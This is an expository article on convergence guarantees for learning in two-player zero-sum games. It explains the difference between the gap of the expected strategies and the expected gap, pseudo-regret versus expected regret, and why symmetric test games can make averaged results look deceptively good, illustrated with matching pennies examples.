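# Expected-Strategy and Single-Run Convergence Guarantees for Learning in Games

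## Learning a zero-sum game by repeated play

In the theory of learning in games, a convergence guarantee is a theorem that bounds how far players' behaviour is from an equilibrium after a given number of rounds. The players do not know the game, but they play it repeatedly and adjust their behaviour to the payoffs they receive. When the payoffs they observe depend on chance, so does their later behaviour, and two runs of the same algorithm on the same game can differ. An expected-strategy guarantee applies to the mean of the players' strategies over all possible runs, whereas a single-run guarantee applies to the strategies in the run that actually happens.

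Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, are the natural place to study the difference. Much of the current interest in these games comes from self-play, in which a program trains by playing against itself. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) credit self-play with producing superhuman programs for Go, poker, Stratego and Diplomacy, and cite recent work that treats the alignment of language models with human feedback as a zero-sum game.

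### The game and its equilibrium

A zero-sum matrix game is a table of numbers $A$, with a row for each action of one player and a column for each action of the other. The players choose at the same time. If the row player takes action $i$ and the column player takes action $j$, the row player receives $A_{ij}$ and the column player loses that amount. The entries lie between −1 and 1.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. With $x$ for the row player's mixed strategy and $y$ for the column player's, the row player's mean payoff is

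$$x^\top A y=\sum_{i,j} x_i A_{ij} y_j .$$

The row player tries to maximize this number and the column player tries to minimize it. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the row player shows heads with probability $p$ and the column player with probability $q$, the mean payoff is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Von Neumann's min-max theorem of 1928 guarantees that every zero-sum matrix game has one. All equilibria of such a game give the row player the same mean payoff, called the value of the game. Matching pennies has a single equilibrium, $p=q=1/2$, and the value of the game is zero.

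To measure how far a pair $(x,y)$ is from equilibrium, theorists use the gap, also known as the duality gap or exploitability gap:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(x,y)=\max_{x'} x'^\top A y-\min_{y'} x^\top A y' .$$

Adding and subtracting $x^\top A y$ splits the gap into the amount the row player could gain by switching to a best reply and the amount the column player could gain by doing the same. Neither part can be negative, so the gap is zero exactly at equilibrium. If the gap is at most $\varepsilon$, neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, so the pair is an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, 2026) prefer the gap to a distance between probability distributions because such a distance has no strategic meaning.

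In matching pennies the best reply to $q$ is a pure one, heads if $q>1/2$ and tails if $q<1/2$, and it earns $|2q-1|$. The column player can likewise hold the row player to $-|2p-1|$. The gap is therefore

$$\mathrm{Gap}=|2p-1|+|2q-1| .$$

If the row player shows heads 60% of the time and the column player mixes evenly, the mean payoff is still zero, as at equilibrium. But the gap is 0.2, because a column player who switched to always playing tails would win 0.2 a round on average. A player can therefore be exploitable for a long time without losing on average, as long as the opponent does not notice.

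### The learning loop and what the players observe

Neither player knows $A$ at the start. In round $t$, the row player has a strategy $x_t$ and the column player has a strategy $y_t$. After they play, each player receives some feedback and applies an update rule to the old strategy and the feedback to get $x_{t+1}$ or $y_{t+1}$. A run is one realised history of this process.

Most of this literature also requires the learners to be uncoupled. Hart and Mas-Colell introduced the term in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, defining a process as uncoupled if each player's rule does not depend on the other players' payoff functions. They showed that no such process is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in games generally, even when the equilibrium is unique. Convergence is easier in zero-sum games, where the term now has a stricter meaning. Each learner uses only its own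 actions and payoffs, does not see the opponent's actions, and does not communicate. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The Harder Path* that this requirement is hard to make exact, since a player could pass information by choosing strategies in an artificial pattern that affects the other's payoffs.

What a learner can do depends heavily on the feedback it gets. The table shows what the row player sees in one round of matching pennies with $p=0.6$ and $q=0.7$.

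| Feedback | What the row player observes | In this round |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The mean payoff of each of its actions against $y_t$, that is, the vector $Ay_t$ | 0.4 for heads, −0.4 for tails |
| Realised | The payoff of each of its actions against the action the column player drew | 1 for heads and −1 for tails with probability 0.7, the reverse with probability 0.3 |
| Sampled bandit | The payoff of the action pair drawn | 1 with probability 0.54, −1 with probability 0.46 |
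| Value bandit | The single number $x_t^\top A y_t$ | 0.08 |

Gradient feedback is the most informative kind of feedback and the least realistic. Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, call strategies that react to the opponent's exact mixture "telepathic", because players in ordinary repeated play see each other's actions, not the probabilities behind them. Gradient feedback can also hide what happens in play. In an example from Foster, Li and colleagues (2016), *Learning in Games*, two players each pick one of two bins, and each player's loss is the number of players in the chosen bin. If both start by choosing each bin with probability 1/2, the bins have equal expected losses and a learner with gradient feedback never changes its strategy, although the players' actual losses vary from round to round.

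The word "bandit" comes from the multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler who sees only the payout of the slot machine just tried. Authors use it for both of the last two rows of the table, value feedback and sampled feedback, and disagree about which is the standard meaning. Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics*, call value feedback standard and sampled feedback a variant. That fits their setting, in which a player picks a point from a convex set, such as a price or a division of resources, and the point itself is the move. In work on matrix games, "bandit" usually means sampled feedback. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, define bandit feedback as the payoff of the selected actions, and *The Harder Path* objects that value feedback leaves out the randomness of a bandit problem.

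The two kinds of feedback give the player different information. With sampled feedback, the row player in the table sees a noisy payoff, 1 or −1, but knows which of its actions earned it. With value feedback, it sees exactly 0.08, but this number averages the payoffs from heads and tails, so the player has to vary its strategy and compare the results to separate them. Maiti and colleagues say that results under the two models are "not directly comparable" even when the strategies in both are ordinary probability distributions over finitely many actions. The same exponent in two theorems, one for each model, therefore does not mean that the algorithms are equally good.

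### Why the strategy at round t is random

Chance can enter the loop in three places. The players draw their actions from their mixed strategies. The payoff of a given pair of actions may be noisy, with $A_{ij}$ only its mean. A learner may also randomise on purpose in order to explore. This deliberate randomisation matters most under value feedback, where it may be the only source of chance. For example, the algorithm of Maiti and colleagues flips a fair coin each round to decide whether to play its current estimate or a slightly perturbed version of it, so its strategies vary from run to run even though every payoff it observes is exact.

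The strategy $x_t$ is computed from the feedback of rounds 1 to $t-1$, so it is random too, even after a single update. For example, multiplicative weights multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{\eta u}$, where $u$ is the action's payoff and $\eta$ is a step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If both players of matching pennies start at one half and use realised feedback with $\eta=0.1$, the row player's probability of heads in round 2, $p_2$, is about 0.55 if the column player's first draw is heads and about 0.45 if it is tails. The two draws are equally likely, so the mean of $p_2$ is exactly 0.5, although $p_2$ itself is never 0.5.

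Under gradient feedback, the same rule started at the same point would stay at one half forever. For the version with drawn actions and a fixed step size, Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021) proved in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* that the strategies leave the neighbourhood of a fully mixed equilibrium wherever they start. They also proved that in two-player games the players end up spending almost all their time on strategies that are practically pure. In matching pennies, pure strategies are the most exploitable.

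### Averages over rounds and averages over runs

Averaging can mean two things here. The average iterate, $\bar x_T=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T x_t$, is the average of the strategies used so far in a single run, whereas the last iterate $x_T$ is the strategy in use now. The expected strategy, $\mathbb E[x_t]$, is the average of the strategies at a fixed round $t$ across all possible runs. In the run of matching pennies that opened with heads from the column player, the last iterate after two rounds is 0.55 and the average iterate is 0.525, while the expected strategy at round 2 is 0.5. A player can compute the average iterate from its own records, but not the expected strategy, which depends on draws that never took place.

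The classical theory is about the average iterate, and it rests on regret. A player's regret after $T$ rounds is the total payoff of the best fixed strategy in hindsight minus the total payoff of the strategies it used:

$$R^x_T=\max_{x}\sum_{t=1}^T x^\top A y_t-\sum_{t=1}^T x_t^\top A y_t ,$$

and similarly $R^y_T$ for the column player with the signs reversed. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than $T$. When the two regrets are added, the payoffs actually earned cancel, and because the payoff is linear in each strategy, what remains is $T$ times the gap of the averages:

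$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar x_T,\bar y_T)=\frac{R^x_T+R^y_T}{T}.$$

If both regrets are of order $\sqrt T$, which standard algorithms achieve, the gap of the average iterates shrinks like $T^{-1/2}$. *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999) uses this idea to solve games approximately and to prove the min-max theorem. But the identity depends on the strategies only through their sums, so it does not limit how far each one strays as long as the deviations cancel over time. In matching pennies, the players have an incentive to cycle. When the row player leans towards heads, the column player moves towards tails. Tails then becomes attractive to the row player, whose shift draws the column player back to heads.

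In *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied a broad family of no-regret rules, including multiplicative weights, in continuous time with gradient feedback. They proved that in any zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium, almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point again and again. The proof uses a quantity that stays constant along the run. For multiplicative weights in matching pennies, this means that the product $p(1-p)q(1-q)$ stays constant, so the players move along closed loops around the equilibrium. If they start at $p=0.7$, $q=0.5$, the gap starts at 0.4 and keeps moving between 0.4 and about 0.58, while each player's time-averaged strategy converges to one half.

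Bailey and Piliouras (2018) showed in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that the loops become outward spirals when play proceeds in discrete rounds. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (2019) illustrates the effect on a rescaled matching pennies game with step size 0.1. Over some thousands of rounds, a small square of starting points circles the equilibrium and stretches into a long thin shape, so starting points that were close together end up far apart.

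With gradient feedback, the last iterate of multiplicative weights converges if the rule is made "optimistic", meaning that it counts the most recent payoff twice. This fix does not carry over to play in which people see only each other's drawn actions. Muthukumar and colleagues studied two-by-two games whose only equilibrium is fully mixed. They ruled out almost sure convergence of the current strategies to equilibrium for learners that have the best possible regret rate and respond monotonically to the opponent's average past behaviour, and they extended the result to optimistic variants. They attribute the failure to the randomness of the draws, since such a learner keeps reacting to chance runs in the opponent's actions even when the opponent already plays the equilibrium strategy.

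Last-iterate convergence therefore needs algorithms designed for it. These are useful in practice because the last iterate is what the players are actually playing, and because the average can be hard to form, since there is no clear way to average strategies stored as neural networks. According to Hait and colleagues, low regret requires good strategies only in most rounds, but last-iterate convergence requires them in every round, which leaves little room to try actions that may turn out to be bad.

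With random feedback, "the last iterate converges" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to $x_t$ or to its mean. If a theorem shows only that the pair $(\mathbb E[x_k],\mathbb E[y_k])$ is close to equilibrium at round $k$, Maiti and colleagues say that convergence holds "only in expectation". They consider this weaker because it does not ensure convergence along a single trajectory and may take several runs to yield an equilibrium. Other papers use "in expectation" for a bound on the mean of the gap itself, which is a stronger statement. "Trajectory" here means a run of the learning process. In reinforcement learning, "single trajectory" can also mean data collected in one continuing sequence of states without resets, as in Zhang (2026), *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, and Wang (2026), *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing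 Trajectory*.

Several runs are needed because the expected strategy $\mathbb E[x_k]$ is a mean over runs of the process. Someone who can restart the process many times can estimate it by averaging the round-$k$ strategies from the separate runs. Players who go through the process only once have a single draw of $x_k$, and a theorem about the mean does not bound how far that draw is from it.

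## The gap of the expected strategy and the expected gap

When the strategies at round $t$ are random, there are two ways to reduce their distance from equilibrium to one number. One can average the strategies over all runs and take the gap of the averages, or take the gap in each run and average the gaps:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\mathbb E[x_t],\mathbb E[y_t])\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb E[\mathrm{Gap}(x_t,y_t)].$$

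An expected-strategy guarantee is a theorem that the gap of the expected strategies tends to zero. An expected-gap guarantee is a theorem that the expected gap tends to zero. Because the gap is never negative, a small expected gap means that the gap is small in most runs, which a small gap of the expected strategies does not imply. Maiti and colleagues attribute the weaker, expected-strategy kind of guarantee to *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* (2024), by Dong and colleagues.

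The expected gap and the gap of the expected strategies can differ after a single update. In the earlier example of multiplicative weights in matching pennies, each player shows heads with probability 0.55 or 0.45 in round 2. The gap is about 0.2 in every run, so the expected gap is also about 0.2, but the gap of the expected strategies is zero.

### Convexity and the coin-flip example

Fix a pair of rival strategies $x'$ and $y'$, where $x'$ plays against $y$ and $y'$ plays against $x$, and write

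$$\phi(x,y;x',y')=x'^\top A y-x^\top A y' .$$

The gap of $(x,y)$ is the largest value of $\phi$ over all rivals. For fixed rivals, $\phi$ is linear in $(x,y)$, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. Jensen's inequality then gives

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\mathbb E[x],\mathbb E[y])\le\mathbb E[\mathrm{Gap}(x,y)].$$

This can be shown without the general theorem. In each run, the rivals that do best against the expected strategies do at most as well as the best rivals for that run. Their average over runs, which is the gap of the expected strategies, is therefore at most the expected gap. So every expected-gap guarantee is also an expected-strategy guarantee, at the same rate or better.

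The converse is false. Suppose each player of matching pennies ends up at a pure strategy, heads in half of the runs and tails in the other half. The expected strategies are even mixtures, which form the equilibrium, so their gap is zero. But in every run the gap $|2p-1|+|2q-1|$ is 2, the largest possible with payoffs between −1 and 1.

The gap of the expected strategy is smaller than the expected gap only when the best replies change from run to run. If the column player mixes evenly and the row player's $p$ is 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability, the gap is 0.2 or 0.6, so the expected gap is 0.4. The expected strategy, $p=0.7$, also has a gap of 0.4. Tails is the column player's best reply in both cases, so the errors have the same sign and do not cancel.

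### When the rivals are chosen

Both quantities contain the same expression, $\phi$, and differ only in the order of two operations:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\mathbb E[x],\mathbb E[y])=\max_{x',y'}\mathbb E[\phi(x,y;x',y')],\qquad \mathbb E[\mathrm{Gap}(x,y)]=\mathbb E\Big[\max_{x',y'}\phi(x,y;x',y')\Big].$$

The equation on the left holds because $\phi$ is linear, so its mean is its value at the mean strategies. The pair of rivals on the left must be the same for all runs, while the pair on the right can differ from run to run.

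An opponent who knows the game and the algorithm but has not watched the run faces a row player whose next action has distribution $\mathbb E[x_t]$. The gap of the expected strategies limits what this opponent can gain. A second opponent, who has watched closely enough to work out $x_t$, can adapt to it but still does not see the row player's next action in advance. The expected gap measures how much this opponent can gain on average by adapting. In the coin-flip example, the first opponent can at best break even, while the second wins every round.

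The gap of the expected strategies is also unaffected by correlation between the players. Suppose the two coins always agree, so that both players show heads in half of the runs and tails in the rest. The expected strategies are still at equilibrium, but the row player wins 1 in every run of a game whose value is zero. Uncoupled learners can become correlated like this without communicating, since the same past draws affect both of them. A small expected gap rules out such a payoff, because the mean payoff $x^\top A y$ in any run differs from the value of the game by at most that run's gap.

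If payoffs are not linear in each player's strategy, a third quantity can differ from both the gap of the expected strategies and the expected gap. It is the gap in expected payoff when the best rivals are chosen once and held fixed across runs. In matching pennies, write $a=2p-1$ and $b=2q-1$, so that the payoff is $ab$ with both numbers between −1 and 1. Suppose the column player must also pay the row player $b^2$ for departing from an even mixture. The payoff $ab+b^2$ is convex in $b$, and the equilibrium is still $a=b=0$. If $a$ and $b$ are each 1 or −1 with equal chance, the gap of the expected strategies is 0. The best fixed rivals give 1, because $b^2$ equals 1 in every run and does not average out. Choosing the best rivals separately in each run gives the expected gap, which is 2.25. In a matrix game the first two quantities would be equal, so a bound that holds for every fixed rival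 is equivalent to a bound on the gap of the expected strategies. In games with curved payoffs, the bound for every fixed rival is stronger than a bound on the gap of the expected strategies but weaker than a bound on the expected gap.

### Weak and strong gaps in optimization

Research on stochastic saddle-point problems makes the same distinction under other names. In such a problem, one variable minimizes and another maximizes an average loss over an unknown population, and the algorithm sees only a random sample of data. Bassily, Guzmán and Menart (2023), in *Differentially Private Algorithms for the Stochastic Saddle Point Problem with Optimal Rates*, call the expected gap of the output the strong gap. The weak gap takes the expectation first and then chooses the rivals. In their definition of the weak gap, the rivals may depend on the algorithm's random choices but not on the sample,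 while in other papers they may depend on neither.

Their example of the difference is matching pennies in another notation. The loss is $w\theta$, with both variables between −1 and 1. The data are fair coin flips, recorded as 1 or −1, and do not affect the loss. The algorithm sets $w$ to the majority result in the first half of the sample and $\theta$ to the majority result in the second half. Its weak gap is 0 and its strong gap is 2. They point out that the weak gap measures how well a rival can exploit $w=0$, which the algorithm never outputs.

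Bassily and colleagues write that the strong gap bounds the most profitable deviation by either player, whereas the weak gap carries no general guarantee. The second claim seems slightly too harsh, because the weak gap still limits what an opponent who has not seen the output can expect to win. But the weak gap gives no guarantee for any particular output the algorithm produces.

Researchers have settled for the weak gap because it is easier to bound. Differential privacy requires that an algorithm's output depend very little on any one person's record. Before this 2023 work, private algorithms for general convex-concave problems had optimal rates only for the weak gap. The proofs used stability. If replacing one record moves the output by at most $\Delta$ on average, the weak gap exceeds the gap measured on the sample by at most a constant times $\Delta$. For the strong gap, the best comparable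 bound was of order $\sqrt\Delta$ and required a smooth loss. With $\Delta=0.0001$, the first bound is of order 0.0001 and the second is of order 0.01.

A large difference between the gaps requires outputs that vary a lot. Bassily and colleagues bound the difference by the root-mean-square distance of the output from its mean, multiplied by a constant for how quickly the loss can change. Matrix games have a simple version of this bound:

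$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Gap}(x,y)]-\mathrm{Gap}(\mathbb E[x],\mathbb E[y])\le \mathbb E\|x-\mathbb E[x]\|_1+\mathbb E\|y-\mathbb E[y]\|_1 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities. It holds because no payoff exceeds 1 in size, so moving $y$ by some amount in this norm changes the payoff of any row action by at most that amount. In the coin-flip example both terms on the right are 1, and the bound is exact.

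An expected-strategy guarantee therefore implies an expected-gap guarantee if the spread across runs also vanishes. Bassily and colleagues prove their result this way. Their algorithm works in stages, each with a fresh batch of data and a stronger penalty for moving away from earlier outputs. They first bound the gap of a stage's expected output, which nobody could compute in practice, and then use stability to show that the actual output is close to the expected output.

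If a matrix game's only equilibrium is pure, the spread vanishes automatically. The probability of the equilibrium action cannot exceed 1, so its mean can approach 1 only if the probability is close to 1 in most runs. Errors can cancel in the limit only if the game has a mixed equilibrium or several equilibria.

### Pseudo-regret and expected regret

Bandit theory has the same pair of quantities for a single learner. Let $u_{i,t}$ be the payoff of action $i$ in round $t$ and $i_t$ the action that the learner draws. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, define

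$$\text{pseudo-regret}=\max_i\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T(u_{i,t}-u_{i_t,t})\Big],\qquad
\text{expected regret}=\mathbb E\Big[\max_i\sum_{t=1}^T(u_{i,t}-u_{i_t,t})\Big].$$

Pseudo-regret compares the learner with the action that is best on average over all runs, while expected regret compares it with the action that turned out best in each run. Suppose two slot machines independently pay 1 or −1 with equal chance. Every way of playing them has a pseudo-regret of zero. But after $T$ rounds, the luckier machine has paid a total of about $\sqrt{T/\pi}$ on average, so the expected regret after 10,000 rounds is about 56.

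Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prefer pseudo-regret for slot machines with fixed odds. The example shows why, since the expected regret of 56 comes entirely from luck, and no learner could have known which machine to pick. In general, random fluctuations make expected regret grow at least as fast as $\sqrt T$, while good algorithms keep pseudo-regret on the order of $\log T$.

This argument does not apply to games, where the payoffs come from an opponent who reacts to the learner. If an opponent fixes all the payoffs in advance, the best action in hindsight is the same in every run and the two regrets coincide. If the payoffs depend on the learner's past draws, the best action can differ between runs. Pseudo-regret then has no natural interpretation, according to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi.

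In a zero-sum game it does have an interpretation once both players' pseudo-regrets are added together. The payoffs actually earned cancel, as they did for ordinary regret, and the sum is exactly

$$T\cdot\mathrm{Gap}(\mathbb E[\bar x_T],\mathbb E[\bar y_T]),$$

where $\bar x_T$ and $\bar y_T$ are the average iterates. Adding the two expected regrets instead gives $T$ times the expected gap of the frequencies with which the players drew their actions. Pseudo-regret bounds thus lead to expected-strategy guarantees for averages over rounds, and expected-regret bounds lead to expected-gap guarantees.

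Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm, applies exponential weights to estimated payoffs. The estimate for the drawn action is its payoff divided by the probability of drawing it, and the estimate for every other action is zero. With $K$ actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its pseudo-regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$, or about 1,665 for two actions and a million rounds. The range of payoffs in matching pennies is twice as wide, so if two Exp3 learners play it for a million rounds, the gap of their expected average strategies is at most 0.007.

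This bound does not control the regret in a single run, because dividing by small probabilities makes the estimates very noisy. Even if the learner mixes in some uniform exploration, as the original version of Exp3 did, the variance of a cumulative estimate can be of order $T^{3/2}$. Its typical error is then of order $T^{3/4}$, more than the $\sqrt T$ that the proof needs. A variant called Exp3.P adds a small bonus to every estimate, larger for actions that the learner rarely plays, so that the total estimate for an action is very unlikely to fall far below its true total. This gives a bound that holds with high probability, and integrating it over the probability of failure gives a bound on expected regret, even against an opponent who reacts to the learner's play. For two actions and a million rounds, the expected-regret bound is about 7,760. It grows with $T$ at the same rate as the earlier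 bound, but its constant is nearly five times as large.

### Where a proof loses the stronger statement

Convergence proofs with noisy feedback often arrive at the weaker guarantee for a simple reason. Let $\hat g_t$ be the row player's estimate of its payoff vector $Ay_t$, and let $\varepsilon_t=\hat g_t-Ay_t$ be the error, which has mean zero given the past. A standard regret analysis starts with an inequality that holds in every run and for every rival $x'$:

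$$\sum_{t=1}^T(x'-x_t)^\top\hat g_t\le B_T ,$$

where a suitable step size keeps the mean of $B_T$ to the order of $\sqrt T$. Replacing the estimates by the true payoffs gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T(x'-x_t)^\top Ay_t\le B_T+\sum_{t=1}^Tx_t^\top\varepsilon_t-\sum_{t=1}^Tx'^\top\varepsilon_t .$$

The player chooses $x_t$ before the noise of round $t$ arrives, so each term $x_t^\top\varepsilon_t$ has mean zero. If $x'$ is fixed in advance, each $x'^\top\varepsilon_t$ also has mean zero, and the expected left-hand side is at most $\mathbb E[B_T]$ for every such $x'$. Taking the maximum over $x'$ after the expectation bounds the pseudo-regret, which is the maximum of an expectation.

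To bound expected regret, we must take the maximum before the expectation, so $x'$ depends on the noise. The best action in hindsight tends to be one whose payoffs the learner happened to underestimate. If the errors for two actions are independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal chance, the last term can be as large as the larger of two random sums, which has a mean of about 56 after 10,000 rounds, as in the slot-machine calculation.

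The same thing can happen in a proof about the current strategies. It may show that $\mathbb E[\phi(x_t,y_t;x',y')]$ is at most $\epsilon_t$ for every fixed pair of rivals. In a matrix game, the gap of the expected strategies is then at most $\epsilon_t$, but the realised gap could still be 2 in every run.

### The auxiliary sequence

For averages over rounds there is a neat repair. Juditsky, Nemirovski and Tauvel (2008), in *Solving variational inequalities with Stochastic Mirror-Prox algorithm*, introduce an imaginary second learner, which exists only in the proof. Its strategies $v_1,v_2,\dots$ follow an ordinary no-regret update, but its payoff vector in round $t$ is the negative of the noise, $-\varepsilon_t$. The troublesome term then splits in two:

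$$-\sum_{t=1}^Tx'^\top\varepsilon_t=\sum_{t=1}^T(x'-v_t)^\top(-\varepsilon_t)-\sum_{t=1}^Tv_t^\top\varepsilon_t .$$

The first sum on the right is the imaginary learner's regret against the noise. A regret bound holds in every run and for all rivals at once, so it covers a rival chosen with hindsight. The second sum has mean zero because $v_t$ depends only on earlier noise. A real player could not compute $v_t$ because they don't know the errors, but the proof requires only that the sequence exists.

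If the imaginary learner uses multiplicative weights and the errors lie between −1 and 1, its regret is at most $\sqrt{2T\ln K}$. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 118, roughly twice the exact figure of 56. Divided by $T$, this bound adds only 0.012 to the bound on the gap of the average. With finitely many actions, one could also bound the largest of the $K$ noise sums directly, but the auxiliary sequence also works for other convex strategy sets.

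Juditsky and colleagues use it to analyse a method that takes two noisy steps in each round. The first is a trial step, and the second starts from the same point as the first but uses payoff estimates taken at the trial point. The method outputs the average of the trial points. In games with smooth payoffs, they prove that the expected gap of this average is at most of order $1/T+\sigma/\sqrt T$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the noise. The proof still compares the strategies with rivals, but it bounds the expected gap.

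Sampled bandit feedback does not automatically meet the condition on the noise. As Fiegel and colleagues note, estimates that divide by the probability of the drawn action are unbiased, but their variance can grow without limit as that probability approaches zero. A proof then needs either a minimum level of exploration or a measure of the noise that gives less weight to rarely played actions.

A more basic limitation is that the auxiliary sequence controls a sum over many rounds. The noise adds about $\sqrt T$ to this sum, which is negligible after dividing by $T$, but a bound on the sum does not control the last iterate. Fiegel and colleagues therefore avoid rivals altogether. In an informal version of their argument, they track the length of the vector of the players' payoff gradients at the current strategies. This length is a property of the realised run, so a bound on its mean already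 concerns individual runs. They find that the length shrinks like $t^{-1/4}$ on average if the noise has bounded variance and the strategies are unconstrained.

### Comparison with a single equilibrium

Some proofs compare the current strategies with only one pair of rivals, an equilibrium $(x^*,y^*)$. They bound

$$x^{*\top}Ay-x^\top Ay^* .$$

This number is never negative, because $x^*$ earns at least the value of the game against any $y$, and no $x$ earns more than the value against $y^*$. It is zero at equilibrium, but it can also be zero elsewhere, so it is not a reliable measure of progress. In matching pennies it is zero for every pair of strategies, because $x^*$ and $y^*$ are even mixtures. An even mixture has a mean payoff of zero whatever the opponent does, so both terms are zero.

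| Measure | Rivals | Both players always show heads | Each player is pure, by a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean comparison with the equilibrium | The equilibrium strategies | 0 | 0 |
| Gap of the expected strategies | The best pair against the means | 2 | 0 |
| Expected gap | The best pair in each run | 2 | 2 |

The comparison with the equilibrium fails even without randomness across runs. If both players always show heads, the column player could gain 2 by switching to tails, but the measure does not reflect this gain. The same happens in every matrix game with a fully mixed equilibrium, because each equilibrium strategy makes all the opponent's actions equally good.

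In other games the measure detects some mistakes but not others. Suppose the row player of matching pennies has a third action, forfeit, which always loses 1. If the row player forfeits with probability $r$, the comparison with the equilibrium equals $r$, regardless of any imbalance between heads and tails.

This quantity appears in proofs because it determines how fast the players approach the equilibrium. For multiplicative weights in continuous time with gradient feedback, the relative entropy, a standard measure of distance from $(x_t,y_t)$ to the equilibrium, decreases at exactly this rate. In matching pennies the rate is zero everywhere, so the relative entropy stays constant and the players move in the closed loops that Mertikopoulos and colleagues found.

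Changing the game can make the comparison useful. Write the payoff of matching pennies as $ab$ again, and charge each player for departing from an even mixture, so that the payoff becomes

$$ab-\frac{\lambda}{2}a^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}b^2 .$$

The comparison with the equilibrium $a=b=0$ is now $\frac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2)$, which is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium. More generally, Bassily and colleagues use the fact that in a game with this kind of curvature, the squared distance to the equilibrium is at most $2/\lambda$ times the comparison. This distance is measured from the realised strategies in each run and cannot cancel between runs, so if the mean of the comparison tends to zero, so does the expected gap. The factor $2/\lambda$ makes the bound weak when the charge is small, but in most games a large charge moves the equilibrium away from that of the original game.

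## Examples in which the expected strategy converges and the runs do not

Ordinary learning rules can produce the same pattern as the coin flips in the previous section, which did not come from a learning rule. The expected strategies are at equilibrium, but the strategies in each run are far from it. This happens almost automatically in symmetric games.

### Symmetric games

Matching pennies stays the same if both players swap the names of heads and tails, because coins that matched before still match. Suppose that each player's learning rule treats the two actions alike and starts from an even mixture. Take any run and swap heads and tails throughout, in both players' draws and in any other random choices they make. The result is another possible run with the same probability, in which the chances of heads at round $t$ are $1-p_t$ and $1-q_t$ instead of $p_t$ and $q_t$. So $p_t$ and $1-p_t$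 have the same distribution, and therefore the same mean:

$$\mathbb E[p_t]=\mathbb E[1-p_t]=\tfrac12 ,\qquad \mathbb E[q_t]=\tfrac12 .$$

This argument does not require the players to learn. A player who repeats its first draw forever meets the conditions, and so does one who becomes less likely to repeat an action each time that action wins. If both players repeat their first draws forever, the gap is 2 in every run from round 2 on, while the gap of the expected strategies is zero at every round. Every rule that ignores the labels has an expected-strategy guarantee for this game and this starting point, so the guarantee is trivial here.

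In rock-paper-scissors, both players can rename rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock without changing who wins. The probabilities of the three actions at round $t$ then have the same distribution, and since they add up to one, each has a mean of 1/3, which is the equilibrium strategy. Swapping only rock and paper would not work, because it reverses some outcomes.

The argument applies to any zero-sum matrix game in which, for any two actions of a player, both players' actions can be renamed so that the first action becomes the second and the payoffs stay the same. The expected strategies in such a game are uniform, and they form an equilibrium because averaging any equilibrium over all these renamings gives a uniform equilibrium.

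Outside zero-sum games, the expected strategies can differ from those reached in any run, even when every run converges. In the two-bin game of Foster and colleagues, swapping the bins leaves the costs unchanged. Suppose the players end up in different bins in every run, with the two arrangements equally likely. Each run then converges to an equilibrium in which each player's cost is 1. The expected strategies are even mixtures, which form a worse equilibrium with an average cost of 1.5 per player.

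This matters for experiments because matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors are common test games. When every run starts from uniform strategies, the average strategy over many runs will be close to equilibrium whatever the algorithm does. Plotting the gap in each run avoids this problem.

### A good learner against an opponent at equilibrium

The players who repeat their first draw are obviously bad learners, but a learner with the best possible order of regret can fail too. Suppose the column player of matching pennies already plays the equilibrium strategy and tosses a fair coin in every round. The row player sees the coin and applies multiplicative weights to all the payoffs so far, with step size $1/\sqrt t$. Let $S_t$ be the number of heads minus the number of tails that the column player has shown. Heads would have earned the row player $2S_t$ more than tails, so its probability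 of heads is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2S_t/\sqrt t}} .$$

By the central limit theorem, $S_t/\sqrt t$ is approximately standard normal for large $t$, so the distribution of $p$ converges even though $p$ itself does not. At any late round, $p$ is below 1/4 or above 3/4 in about 58% of runs. The expected gap stays at about 0.56 however long the game lasts, although the mean of $p$ is exactly one half.

Muthukumar and colleagues trace this behaviour to the regret requirement. An opponent could play the equilibrium strategy for most of the game and then show heads for a final stretch of order $\sqrt t$ rounds. To keep its regret at order $\sqrt t$, the learner has to move towards heads by a fixed amount during that stretch. A fair coin also produces surpluses of heads this large by chance, so the learner keeps reacting to them. Under their conditions, there are infinitely many rounds at which the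 learner's strategy has at least a fixed probability of being at least a fixed distance from equilibrium.

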